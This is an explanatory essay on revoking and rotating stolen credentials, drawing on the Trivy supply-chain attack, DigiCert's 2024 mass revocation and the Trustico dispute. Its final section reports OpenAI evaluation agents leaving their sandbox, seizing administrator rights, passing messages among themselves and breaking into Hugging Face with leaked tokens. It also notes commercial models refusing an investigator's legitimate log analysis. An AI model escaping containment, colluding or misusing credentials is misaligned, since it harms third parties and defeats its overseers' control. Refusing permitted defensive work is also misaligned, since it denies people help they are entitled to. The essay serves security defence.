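Robert reproduces a timeline from GitHub's audit logs in which someone was using the token by midday on 27 February. Shortly after midnight on 1 March, the intruder deleted Trivy's published releases in bulk. Aqua's team disclosed the attack that day and rotated its credentials.

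Aqua seems to have replaced the aqua-bot token. Proulx first wrote that it had not, but corrected himself after another researcher noticed failures in a scheduled task that used the token. The task failed six times in a row from 28 February and recovered on the evening of 1 March, probably because someone cancelled the old token and took a day and a half to install the new one. The bulk deletion happened during that day and a half, so the intruder may already have been using a different credential.

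At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the intruder used aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The intruder also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's automation, to malicious code. More than 10,000 automated tasks referred to this add-on. The altered programs copied credentials from the computers they ran on and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

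Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the attack's containment to about 20:38 that evening. But ramimac's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) records the intruder using aqua-bot at 21:31 to plant credential-stealing tasks in other Aqua projects. GitHub's security advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), lists trivy-action as malicious until about 05:40 the next morning.

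On 22 March the intruder published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images* (2026) reports that investigators suspected the intruder had used a service account's token that worked in several GitHub organisations, and that an earlier breach of Aqua's GitHub automation had probably exposed the account.

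Aqua found that its rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and left the intruder with credentials that were still valid, according to its incident report. Itay Shakury, Aqua's vice-president of open source, suggested a second cause to The Hacker News. He said that the rotation "wasn't atomic", meaning that Aqua did not revoke everything at the same moment, and that the attackers might have seen the new tokens. The rotation lasted a few days, according to the advisory.

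| Claim about the Trivy case | Status |
|---|---|
| An intruder stole a privileged token in late February | Aqua's finding |
| The March rotation left the intruder with working credentials | Aqua's finding |
| The intruder had regained access by 22 March | Aqua's finding |
| The intruder copied new credentials during the rotation | Aqua considers it possible |
| Which credential the intruder used on 19 March | Unclear when The Hacker News reported the attack |
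| How many credentials Aqua missed, and why | Not in Aqua's report, as Robert points out |

The two accounts describe different mistakes. If Aqua missed a credential, its list was incomplete. Even with a complete list, an owner who replaces credentials slowly can give an intruder time to steal the new ones. Aqua may have made both mistakes, since the intruder could have used one overlooked credential to read the replacements.

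### Missed credentials

Large organisations have so many credentials that even a careful rotation will probably miss some. Suppose an organisation has to replace *n* credentials and has the same chance *p* of missing each one, independently of the others. It replaces a given credential with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So:

chance that at least one survives = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

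If an organisation has to replace 5,000 credentials and has a 0.1 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is about 99.3 per cent. On average, it would miss five. These numbers are realistic, since Cloudflare missed four out of thousands in 2023.

| Chance of missing each credential | 50 credentials | 500 credentials | 5,000 credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
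| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |

Even halving the error rate, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, would leave a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the 5,000 credentials survives. To have a 95 per cent chance of missing none, the organisation would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they tend to cluster. Cloudflare overlooked all four credentials because it wrongly believed they were unused. Suppose instead that the 5,000 credentials belong to 100 systems with 50 each, and the organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of forgetting each whole system. Any one credential still has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving, but the chance that at least one survives falls to 9.5 per cent. If any do survive, at least 50 will.

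A credential that was not replaced is also harmless unless the intruder has a copy and can use it. The formula therefore gives the chance that rotation is incomplete, which is higher than the chance of a second break-in.

Credentials that are awkward to replace are probably more likely to be left in place. Proulx reported on 20 March that Aqua had not replaced the key it used to sign some of its Linux packages, although the malicious build had exposed that key. Aqua had used it since 2019, and if Aqua replaced it, users who check the signatures would need a new public key.

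An organisation can also prioritise the wrong credentials. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) cites a GitGuardian finding that teams miss 46 per cent of critical leaked credentials when they prioritise only by whether a credential still works.

The owner can avoid some of these errors by cancelling everything issued before a certain time, without going through a list. Aqua eventually took this broad approach. Trivy maintainer itaysk (2026) announced in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* a full reset that left no previously issued credential valid. This works when a service can cancel its credentials as a group, but when credentials are scattered among outside services, the owner still has to know which services those are.

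### Replacements stolen during the rotation

Many credentials can be used to read others. A build system's token, for example, may open the store where a company keeps its database passwords. If the company replaces the passwords before the token, an intruder who has the token can use it to read the new passwords.

Suppose a thief has copied a database password and a build token that can read the company's secrets store. On Monday the company changes the password and puts the new one in the store. That night the thief uses the token to read the new password. When the company replaces the token on Tuesday, it has replaced both stolen credentials, but the thief can still get into the database with the new password.

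Replacing the build token first would have prevented this. But sometimes an intruder can use either of two credentials to read the other's replacement. Neither order is safe then, so the company has to revoke both old credentials before it issues either new one.

Revoking the old credentials before issuing new ones causes an outage, because nothing that needs them can run in between. In the Trivy case, the scheduled task that Proulx examined failed for about 36 hours. Keeping the old credential valid for a while, as in routine rotation, would avoid the outage but give an intruder time to copy the replacement.

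An intruder can also keep access if software leaves a gap of a fraction of a second when it replaces a token. Some issuers replace a refresh token each time a program uses it. If someone later presents the old token, the issuer treats this as a sign of theft and cancels all the tokens descended from it. Wiz's *CVE-2026-53517* describes a flaw in one such system, which did not retire the old token and create the new one in a single step. One stolen token could therefore produce two separate lines of valid tokens, and cancelling one line left the other working.

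### Keys and accounts that the intruder created

An intruder with enough rights can create a new credential that won't be on the list of stolen ones. In 2023, an intruder at Cloudflare added a user account. Thieves did something similar at the European Commission after the Commission installed the malicious version of Trivy through its normal software updates.

CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reports that an intruder obtained one of the European Commission's AWS keys on 19 March. The key had management rights over other Commission AWS accounts. The intruder used it to create a second key for an existing user, which was less conspicuous than creating a new user.

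The Commission's security staff received alerts on 24 March about unusual activity and network traffic. By the next day, the Commission had secured the stolen key and disabled the new one. If it had cancelled only the stolen key, the intruder could have kept access through the new one.

Before the response, the intruder had already taken about 92 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some messages. An extortion group published it on 28 March. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service.

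CERT-EU advises organisations to search their AWS logs for new keys on existing users. The search has to start from the earliest date the intruder could have had access. A search from 24 March, when the Commission received its first alerts, could have missed a key the intruder created days earlier.

### An entry point that is still open

Replacing a credential achieves little if the thief can steal the new one in the same way. Suppose a flaw in a website lets outsiders read the file that stores its database password. The owner changes the password and saves the new one in the same file. The thief reads the file again and is back in the database within minutes.

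An owner who cannot find how the intruder got in can still store the replacement credentials where the intruder is unlikely to reach them, as Microsoft did with its new signing keys in 2023.

Aqua knew how the February theft had happened, but it was still unclear how the intruder got back in when Proulx and ramimac published their accounts in March. ramimac found a change to Trivy's code, dated 16 March, that appeared to come from aqua-bot, which could mean the intruder controlled the account by then. The date is weak evidence because the intruder falsified dates on other changes.

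### Software that reads each new credential

Malicious software on a machine can copy new credentials as soon as they arrive. The altered Trivy scanner collected whatever credentials it could find on companies' build systems before running the real scan. A company that replaced its keys but kept using the same version would have had the new ones stolen at the next build.

On developers' own computers, the malicious version of Trivy also installed a program that kept running and regularly contacted an outside server for more software to run. Updating Trivy did not remove this program. Aqua told users to delete it immediately, but its numbered instructions put replacing credentials second and searching for the program fifth. A developer who followed the steps in order could have put new keys on a computer that the intruder still controlled.

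Moving the new key to another file on the same machine offers little protection. Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through shared software packages, now searches 469 locations for credentials, including cloud settings and the configuration files of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

Microsoft (2026) recommends using each build machine for only one job and having software fetch each credential just before using it. Deleting the machine after the job also deletes anything an intruder left on it. Deleting machines would not have stopped the altered version of Trivy, because each new machine would have downloaded it again.

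### Revoking at once or investigating first

Security teams disagree about whether to revoke a stolen credential immediately. Doing so gives the thief less time to copy files. The European Commission's intruder had six days. CERT-EU's immediate steps include replacing any credentials that Trivy may have exposed, and Aqua gives users the same advice.

The argument for waiting is that an intruder whose credential stops working knows someone has noticed. If they have other ways in, they can switch to one, create more accounts or delete evidence. An owner who first watches quietly may find all these routes and close them together.

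The Trivy intruder interfered with the response. Someone using aqua-bot deleted the discussion in which Aqua had disclosed the February attack, and Sharma (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, also noticed it was gone. Dozens of automated accounts then filled the replacement discussion with meaningless praise. The intruder at Cloudflare viewed internal tickets about the company's response to the Okta breach. These cases show that intruders may watch for signs of a response, but they don't show that early revocation made any of them more destructive.

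The intruder may still destroy data, so the owner needs a recent backup that the intruder's credentials cannot reach, whatever timing they choose. Trivy's releases disappeared in bulk on 1 March, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the group linked to the attack has also carried out destructive attacks on other systems.

Whether to cancel stolen credentials immediately or investigate first depends mainly on how many ways in the intruder has, which the owner often doesn't know at first. If a programmer has published a single API key by mistake, there is no reason to wait, because strangers may already have it and cancelling it reveals nothing useful to them. If an intruder has been inside a company's network for months with several administrator accounts, cancelling one may do little except warn the intruder. A few hours of investigation could then be worthwhile, provided the intruder isn't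 copying or destroying important data.

If a rotation takes several days, the first cancelled credential can warn the intruder, who then has days to use the others. Aqua announced its rotation publicly on 1 March, so the intruder could learn of it without noticing a failed login.

### Closing the way in first

Much of the conflict over timing disappears if the owner treats revocation and replacement as separate steps. The owner can revoke the old credentials early, but should issue new ones only when the intruder can no longer read them. A reasonable order is:

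1. Save the logs, and disconnect the affected machines from the network.
2. Revoke the stolen credentials together, along with any that the intruder created.
3. Fix the flaw that let the intruder in, and rebuild the affected machines.
4. Issue new credentials from a machine that was not affected.
5. Watch for attempts to use the old ones.

The drawback is the outage between the second and fourth steps. A hospital or payment company might be unable to accept an outage of more than a few minutes, so it would have to prepare clean machines before revoking anything.

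Cutting network access stops malicious software on a company's machines from sending out new credentials, but it does not affect a thief who already has a copy. Someone who has stolen an AWS key, for example, can still use it from another computer after the company disconnects the laptop it came from. The owner has to revoke the key or restrict the addresses from which AWS will accept it.

After the March attack, Shakury said Aqua was locking down all automated actions and every token. A lockdown stops automated tasks from exposing replacement credentials during the clean-up, but it also stops the project from publishing releases. Trivy resumed normal work only gradually.

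Limiting what a valid credential can do helps even when a rotation fails. In early March, Aqua turned on a GitHub feature that prevents changes to a release after publication. According to the advisory, this feature protected version 0.35.0 of trivy-action, the only version whose label the intruder did not redirect. Aqua's report gives the same reason in one place, but elsewhere says the intruder left this version alone because the malicious copies were based on it.

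### Short-lived tokens

A short-lived token stops working even if its owner forgets about it. The token that the Trivy intruder stole on 27 February would have been useless by 19 March if it had lasted only an hour. BoostSecurity Labs' *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens for build systems, but acknowledges that an attacker can still use a stolen one before it expires. Aqua said it would move away from long-lived tokens.

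Short lifetimes also reduce the inventory problem. If the organisation with 5,000 credentials replaces 4,900 of them with tokens that expire within an hour, only 100 remain that someone could overlook. At the same 0.1 per cent error rate, the chance that at least one is missed falls from 99.3 to 9.5 per cent.

Short-lived access tokens limit a thief's access only if the thief cannot renew them. The security firm Silverfort points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, stores a long-lived refresh token on the user's computer beside the short-lived access token. A thief who copies both can use the refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires.

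A build system can avoid storing a refresh token. For example, GitHub can confirm each job's identity to a cloud service, which then issues a short-lived token for that job alone. But an intruder who can run code inside the job can get a new token every time the job runs. Short-lived tokens therefore work well against a thief who copied a credential once and left, but much less well against an intruder who can still run code in the job.

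### Tokens bound to a device or a private key

Binding a token to a private key makes a copied token useless on its own. One method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), extends the OAuth standard. The program creates a key pair, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. With every request, the program uses the private key to sign a new statement that names the request's address and type. The service checks the signature before it accepts the token.

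A thief who copies the token cannot sign these statements without the private key. A thief who also copies a signed statement gains little, because the service accepts it for only one kind of request and only for a short time.

Device Bound Session Credentials, which Google proposed for web browsers, does something similar for login sessions. The browser creates a private key, ideally inside a security chip that never releases it. The website gives the browser a short-lived cookie, and the browser must use the key to get the next one. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer loses access when it expires.

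Binding session tokens to a key on the user's device would have helped against the intruders who hijacked Okta customers' sessions in 2023, because they took tokens from uploaded files and used them on their own computers. Binding helps less when the intruder controls the device that holds the key. Malicious software can get a signature from the chip as the browser does, or send requests through the browser. Either way, the service receives a valid token and signature from the right device.

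Revoking the session does not solve this either, as long as the malicious software remains on the laptop. When the employee logs in again, the browser creates a new key, and the intruder can use the new session through the same laptop. But if the security team switches the laptop off, the intruder loses access at once or when the last copied cookie expires. With an ordinary bearer token, the intruder could continue from another computer.

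All this holds only if the private key cannot leave the device. DPoP does not require a security chip, and many programs would keep the key in a file or in memory. The altered Trivy searched both places for credentials, so it could have taken a private key along with the token that the key was meant to protect.

Binding also does not protect passwords. If login requires no second check, an intruder with a stolen password can log in from their own computer and receive a new session bound to their own key.

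## What does mass revocation cost, and how much evidence does it need?

Mass revocation can cut off thousands of legitimate users along with the thief. But if a thief could do far more damage than an outage would, the owner should revoke credentials on weak evidence, even when they probably haven't been stolen.

The outage lasts until the replacement works. Software that renews certificates automatically can keep it short. Staff may have forgotten that a neglected system uses a certificate, and find out only when the system stops. They may also be unable to interrupt a safety-critical system, even if they know exactly what to replace.

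### DigiCert gave its customers 24 hours

In July 2024 DigiCert, a large certificate authority, found a fault in how it had checked that customers controlled their domain names. In one version of the check, the customer creates a subdomain containing a random value from DigiCert. The value must begin with an underscore, which a real website's name cannot do. Since a redesign in 2019, DigiCert's system had sometimes left the underscore out. The fault affected about 0.4 per cent of the relevant checks, according to DigiCert (2024). A security alert from ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, put the total at 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers.

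DigiCert called the danger practically negligible. The random values were so long that the chance of a given address matching one by accident was less than 1 in 10^45. That figure doesn't cover deliberate matches. Some services let customers create their own addresses under a shared domain, and those customers could in principle have passed the check for the whole domain. Nothing in DigiCert's account suggests that anyone did. Nobody had stolen the private keys, so the case can show how disruptive mass revocation is but not whether it stops a thief.

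The industry's rules still required DigiCert to revoke the certificates within 24 hours. According to its incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company took about 20 hours to identify the certificates and email their owners, and counted the 24 hours from then. Many customers missed the warning, and some took it for a phishing message. Most customers could not replace their certificates in a day, including some that used automatic software.

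Alegeus, which runs benefits websites for US employers, sued DigiCert for breach of contract on 30 July. A temporary court order delayed the revocation of Alegeus's certificates by up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. Alegeus told the court that people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, that the company would face penalties and lawsuits, and that it could not estimate how long restoring service would take, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025).

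Less than an hour after the order, DigiCert decided to give customers up to five days. It meant to limit the delay to exceptional cases and asked customers to apply by email in a status notice (DigiCert, 2024). So many applied that its staff could not sort the urgent cases from the rest. On 1 August DigiCert extended the delay to everyone who had not yet finished, and on 3 August it revoked the last of the website certificates. The incident report does not estimate the cost to customers.

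One critic on the public bug report argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything immediately and told customers afterwards, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. Doing so would also have locked people out of their healthcare accounts without warning, even though nobody had stolen the certificates. The argument for revoking before telling customers is much stronger when a thief is already using the key.

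In a later case similar to DigiCert's, the certificate authority SSL.com had to revoke and reissue certificates in April 2026 because it had carried out a domain check in a way that broke the rules. According to its *Compliance Update* (2026), the checks had given correct results and there was no sign of a compromise.

### When revocation is worth the cost

Let *q* be the chance that someone else has a credential, *L* the loss to expect if they do and it stays valid, and *C* the cost of interrupting legitimate use. Leaving the credential alone costs *q* × *L* on average, and revoking it costs *C*. The owner should therefore revoke when

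*q* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a thief could do $5 million of damage with a company's database key, and replacing the key would cost $40,000 in lost sales and staff time. The company should revoke the key if the chance that a thief has it is more than about 0.8 per cent (40,000 / 5,000,000), or 1 in 125.

Most revocations near the threshold will therefore turn out to have been unnecessary. If a company revokes 20 such keys, each with a 5 per cent chance of being held by someone else, it spends $800,000. On average, 19 of the keys will have been safe, but the company will have prevented one loss of $5 million.

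*L* includes only losses that revocation can still prevent, so data the thief has already copied does not count. If the thief has another way in and revocation would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 1.6 per cent. A company that suspects a hidden intruder also has to consider the risk that revocation will alert them.

The formula gives a poor result when the owner counts only their own losses. Suppose customers would bear $4.5 million of the $5 million loss. The owner would then calculate a threshold of 40,000 / 500,000, or 8 per cent, and would not revoke the key at a 5 per cent chance of theft. Customers' expected loss would be $225,000, several times the cost of the outage.

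Fixed deadlines take this decision away from owners and certificate authorities, which is the best defence of the 24-hour rule in the DigiCert case. The risk of an accidental match did not by itself justify the disruption of revocation, but an authority that could excuse its own mistakes would face constant pressure from paying customers to do so. Browser makers press for strict enforcement. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) recounts that Google had announced only a month earlier that Chrome would stop trusting the authority Entrust, partly because Entrust had revoked certificates late. Google told DigiCert that it could not grant exceptions, though it agreed that customers faced real difficulties affecting critical infrastructure.

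The rules already give certificate authorities more time when there is no immediate threat. Until 2018, an authority had 24 hours to revoke a certificate for any of 15 problems. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) relaxed that limit for some of them. An authority still has 24 hours if there is evidence that someone else has the private key, but it has up to five days if there is evidence that someone has misused the certificate.

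### How the thief's identity enters the calculation

Of *q*, *C* and *L*, only *L* depends on who the thief is, because some thieves would do more damage than others. *q* is the chance that anyone other than the owner has the credential, and *C* is what legitimate users lose.

Suppose the company in the example has two suspects. There is a 90% chance that a prankster who would do $50,000 of damage holds the credentials, and a 10% chance that an extortion gang that would do $5 million of damage holds them. Then *L* is 0.9 × $50,000 + 0.1 × $5,000,000 = $545,000.

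| What the company knows | *L* | Revoke if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| It is the gang | $5,000,000 | 0.8% |
| It is probably the prankster | $545,000 | 7.3% |
| It is the prankster | $50,000 | 80% |

If someone has proved that they hold the key, *q* is 100 per cent and the company should revoke it in all three cases. If *q* is 20 per cent, it should revoke the key unless it is certain that any thief is the prankster. Identifying the thief could therefore change the decision only if *q* is 20 per cent and the thief turns out to be the prankster, and the gang might be using the key while the company investigates.

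An investigator who recognises a group's methods may be able to guess which credentials it took, and that guess changes *q*. The company can use the guess without knowing the group's name.

### Evidence about the credential

Public exposure alone is usually enough evidence for revocation. When the monitoring company Codatus briefly published 75 AWS keys, outsiders used up to 42 of them. An owner who finds a key on a public website can therefore assume that *q* is far above 0.8 per cent, even without any sign that a particular person has copied it.

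Unusual activity is weaker evidence, because the owner may have moved office or installed a new program. Suppose that on a given day thieves hold one key in 1,000, and that an alarm goes off for 90 per cent of those keys and 1 per cent of the rest. For a key that sets off the alarm:

*q* = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3%

The alarm is wrong about 11 times out of 12, yet *q* is ten times the threshold in the first example. It would still be worth calling the owner first if a quick call could settle the matter.

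The best evidence is proof that someone else has the private key. In February 2018 DigiCert and Trustico, a British company that resold DigiCert's certificates, disagreed over whether there was such proof. Rowley (2018), in *How do you handle mass revocation requests?*, reports that Trustico asked DigiCert to revoke about 50,000 certificates that customers had ordered through Trustico. DigiCert was wary because the number was so large and its contract with Trustico was ending. It replied that it needed either the customers' consent or evidence that someone else had their keys.

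On 27 February Trustico sent DigiCert a file of about 23,000 private keys. (DigiCert (2018), the company's public statement, says approximately 20,000, a number it later revised, according to TechTarget.) DigiCert checked that the keys matched the certificates and announced the next day that it was revoking them. It did not revoke the other 27,000 or so certificates, for which Trustico had made the same request without sending the keys as proof.

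Trustico denied that anyone had compromised the keys and said it wanted the certificates revoked because it no longer trusted how Symantec had run its systems. A customer wrote in the same discussion that Trustico's website used to generate keys for buyers, which would explain how it came to have them. None of this affected the decision, because only the owner of a website should have its private key, and a reseller had thousands of them and had emailed them to another company. Trustico had planned to replace the certificates automatically, but its system failed, and customers waited a long time to reach its support staff.

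### Could someone revoke other people's credentials out of malice?

If issuers revoke on weak evidence, someone could use false reports to take a competitor's website offline. Researcher Hanno Böck showed in 2017 that this was possible. He obtained certificates for his own test domains from two certificate authorities, Symantec and Comodo, then reported that their private keys had leaked. *Entries tagged as symantec* explains that the keys he supplied were fakes that could not have signed anything, and that he mixed them with real leaked keys to make the report less suspicious. Symantec revoked the certificate. Comodo was not fooled, according to SecurityWeek. Lifehacker Australia reports that Symantec admitted to a gap in how it matched keys to certificates and said it had fixed the problem.

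A certificate authority can prevent false revocation requests by asking for proof of possession, such as a new message signed with the private key. If a stranger can sign with the key, the certificate needs revoking anyway. A thief could still time the request to hurt the owner, but an outage is usually better than leaving the thief with a working key. Passwords are less well protected, because some services lock an account after several wrong guesses, which lets anyone who knows the username lock out its owner.

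However, proof of possession should not be the only accepted evidence, because that rule can leave an impostor's certificate valid. Ryan Sleevi, replying to Rowley, described how an outsider obtained a certificate for google.tg after an apparent break-in at the registry for Togo's domain names. Google could not prove possession of the private key because the outsider had created it, and Google's servers did not support any of the methods that the certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, used to confirm control of a domain. Let's Encrypt revoked the certificate after looking at Google's other evidence and consulting third parties.

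#### Restricting first

Issuers can also begin with a measure that does less harm if the report is false, as AWS does when it quarantines a leaked key. Suppose restricting the company's database key would cost $4,000 and prevent 80 per cent of the $5 million loss. Restriction is worthwhile when *q* is above 4,000 / 4,000,000, or 0.1 per cent. Full revocation costs $36,000 more and saves the remaining $1 million, so it is the better choice when *q* is above 3.6 per cent. Between those two values, the company should restrict the key and keep investigating.

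Website certificates have no such middle stage. The CA/Browser Forum forbids certificate authorities from marking a certificate as suspended, and a revoked certificate has to stay on the revocation list until it expires. If an authority revokes a certificate by mistake, the owner has to get a new one.

#### Replacing faster

Quick replacement reduces the harm from every revocation, whether justified, mistaken or malicious. If an outage costs the company $5,000 an hour, eight hours of manual work account for the $40,000 in the example. Software that finished in six minutes would reduce *C* to $500 and the threshold to 0.01 per cent. The company could then revoke on very slight suspicion, and an attacker would gain little from a false report.

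DigiCert blamed the 2024 delays mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand. Its main remedy was to support ARI, which lets an authority tell a customer's software to renew a certificate early. Critics pointed out that this doesn't help customers without such software. Ryan Dickson of Google suggested a way to reduce the number of revocations instead, which DigiCert liked. An authority could check each domain in several independent ways when it issues a certificate. If one method later proved faulty, the others might be enough to keep the certificate valid.

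#### Rehearsing

A rule proposed by the CA/Browser Forum (2025) now requires each certificate authority to keep a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. The plan must cover how to contact customers, which steps are automatic and who is responsible for what.

An early Mozilla draft would have made the test much more realistic by requiring authorities to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days. In the *MRSP 3.0* discussion (Wilson, 2024), Pedro Fuentes called this "Harsh, but doable", since customers would lose certificates that had nothing wrong with them. Wilson (2025) then changed the draft to allow simulations and discussion exercises, and the Forum's final rule excludes tests that revoke certificates in use. The permitted tests can show whether an authority can find the affected certificates and send its emails on time, but not whether customers will read the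 emails and install replacements, which was DigiCert's bigger problem. Customers can test replacement themselves by replacing a working certificate on an ordinary day and seeing what breaks.

### Who may revoke, and who pays for mistakes?

Either the owner of a website certificate or the authority that issued it can have it revoked. Anyone else can report a problem, and the authority must investigate and send preliminary findings within 24 hours to both the owner and the person who reported it. When the authority chooses a revocation date within the deadlines, it should consider the harm revocation would do and who is complaining. The rules give more weight to a police officer's report of a criminal website than to a shopper's complaint that an order never arrived.

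It is sometimes unclear who counts as a certificate's owner. Trustico, a reseller, argued that its agreement with DigiCert made it the owner, with the right to request revocation. DigiCert thought the owner was the customer who held the key. If DigiCert had accepted Trustico's view, Trustico could have had about 50,000 certificates revoked without asking the customers whose websites used them.

The rules also require owners to agree, before they receive a certificate, that the authority may revoke it immediately if the rules require it. DigiCert confirmed that Alegeus was bound by such an agreement, but the court issued its order before it had seen all the contract documents. The CA/Browser Forum slides say courts typically issue such orders in urgent cases without hearing the other side. The slides also quote a warning that customers could use these orders in large numbers to avoid revocation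 if the practice spreads. Suggested responses included requiring authorities to contest the orders and writing clearer contracts.

Liability for the outage depends partly on whether the authority followed the rules. If it issued and managed the certificate correctly, it may disclaim losses beyond those it agreed to in its published policy. If it did not, it may still try to limit what it owes, but a court may not accept the limit. DigiCert was following the rules when it revoked the certificates, but it had broken the rules when it issued them, and Alegeus based its claim on the faulty issuance. The companies resolved the dispute within days, and the court never decided which of them should bear the cost.

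Certificate authorities must compensate browser makers for losses related to a certificate, with some exceptions. For example, an authority doesn't have to cover a loss caused by a browser displaying a revoked certificate as trustworthy because it failed to check a status that was available online.

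## Did revocation stop the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026?

Revocation was probably only part of what stopped them. Hugging Face revoked the credentials that OpenAI's agents had stolen, but it also cut the agents' network access and rebuilt the machines they controlled. Cutting network access probably did more to end the attack that day, and rotating the credentials made it harder for the agents to come back. At OpenAI, where the agents were running, some were back on the internet within three days of an earlier revocation.

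The agents were AI models working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on sale to the public, did some. OpenAI had switched off its usual product safeguards to measure what the models could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

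### OpenAI's revocation on 5 July

The agents could download software from an internal package service, and many of them logged in with the same credential. On 26 June some agents exploited a flaw in the service to get administrator rights, then created their own administrator accounts. An alert the next day led staff to the ExploitGym evaluation, but they decided it did not need to stop. The agents kept their administrator rights for about eight days, until their activity overloaded the service late on 4 July.

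OpenAI's staff found the unauthorised access while repairing the service on 5 July. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the revocation under 4 July, the date of the outage. OpenAI's staff brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July. They had removed the shared credential from new evaluations and blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator rights.

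Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached a public website. The same day, agents found a new way to leave each other messages in the package service, which, according to Willison, required no login. On 9 July the service issued year-long access tokens to agents that had not logged in, but the agents failed to use them to gain administrator rights.

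OpenAI's report gives no sign that any of the revoked credentials worked again. The agents got back onto the internet through other flaws, so they did not need the old credentials.

OpenAI was also starting new agents, and therefore potential intruders, on its own machines, whereas the owner of a hacked system normally tries to keep intruders out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the experiments OpenAI started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of these agents. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) Revoking a credential also does not undo a model's training. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and had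 sometimes unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour.

### Credentials that were already public

The agents found their first credentials for outside services in publicly available data. On 9 July, one of them found a working login in a public archive of pasted text. The login belonged to a customer of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tokens belonged to Hugging Face users and let anyone holding them add or change files.

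The agent posted all 14 tokens to the message board in OpenAI's package service, so any agent that read the board could use them. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that used the board over the following days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. GitGuardian mentions exposed credentials for only four accounts, perhaps because the agents did not use everything they found.

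Secret scanning is meant to catch this kind of leak. Hugging Face had issued the tokens and ran the site where they were exposed, so it could have found and cancelled them without another company's report. The agent found the tokens about 19 hours before secrets first leaked from Hugging Face's production systems, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The slowest automatic quarantine in the Codatus test took nine hours, which would have been quick enough to stop the tokens working before that leak.

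Cancelling the 14 tokens might only have delayed the agents, though. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were also trying to open their own accounts. The flaws that let them into the production systems were in the software that processed users' datasets, so a new account might have worked as well as a stolen one.

OpenAI had also missed an earlier opportunity on 26 May, when agents in unrelated research found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create files and a small program on the site. An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access around that time. OpenAI's report does not mention anyone asking Hugging Face to revoke the tokens, and says there is no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack.

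### How Hugging Face shut the agents out

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that handled datasets at Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, source code and staff messaging.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that one stolen system credential gave administrator rights over several groups of servers, because of an old configuration mistake. The agents also copied a signing key and made valid tokens with it, as Storm-0558 had done at Microsoft.

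Most of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings, but according to noze, the company did not prioritize them highly enough or connect them in time. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after the first leak of production secrets. The security team had already cut network access by then.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the rest of the response. The company fixed the flaws, removed the agents' foothold and rebuilt the affected machines. It revoked and rotated the affected credentials, and began to rotate others as a precaution. It still did not know which model the agents ran on, or whether that model was a commercial service with its safeguards bypassed or one the attacker had downloaded.

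Identifying which credentials the agents had taken was harder, because they had encoded and encrypted much of what they sent out. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets, noze reports. If Hugging Face had revoked only those, the other three-quarters would have stayed valid. The company found the rest by reproducing the agents' encryption key.

Hugging Face used AI models for this analysis because the agents had left a record of more than 17,000 actions. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, since their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own servers, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days.

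### Was it the rotation, the network cut or the rebuilding?

Hugging Face's disclosure gives neither the order nor the times of these measures, so their effects are hard to separate. Each removes a different kind of access:

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting network access | Commands to the machines the agents controlled, and data coming back | Stolen credentials for services elsewhere |
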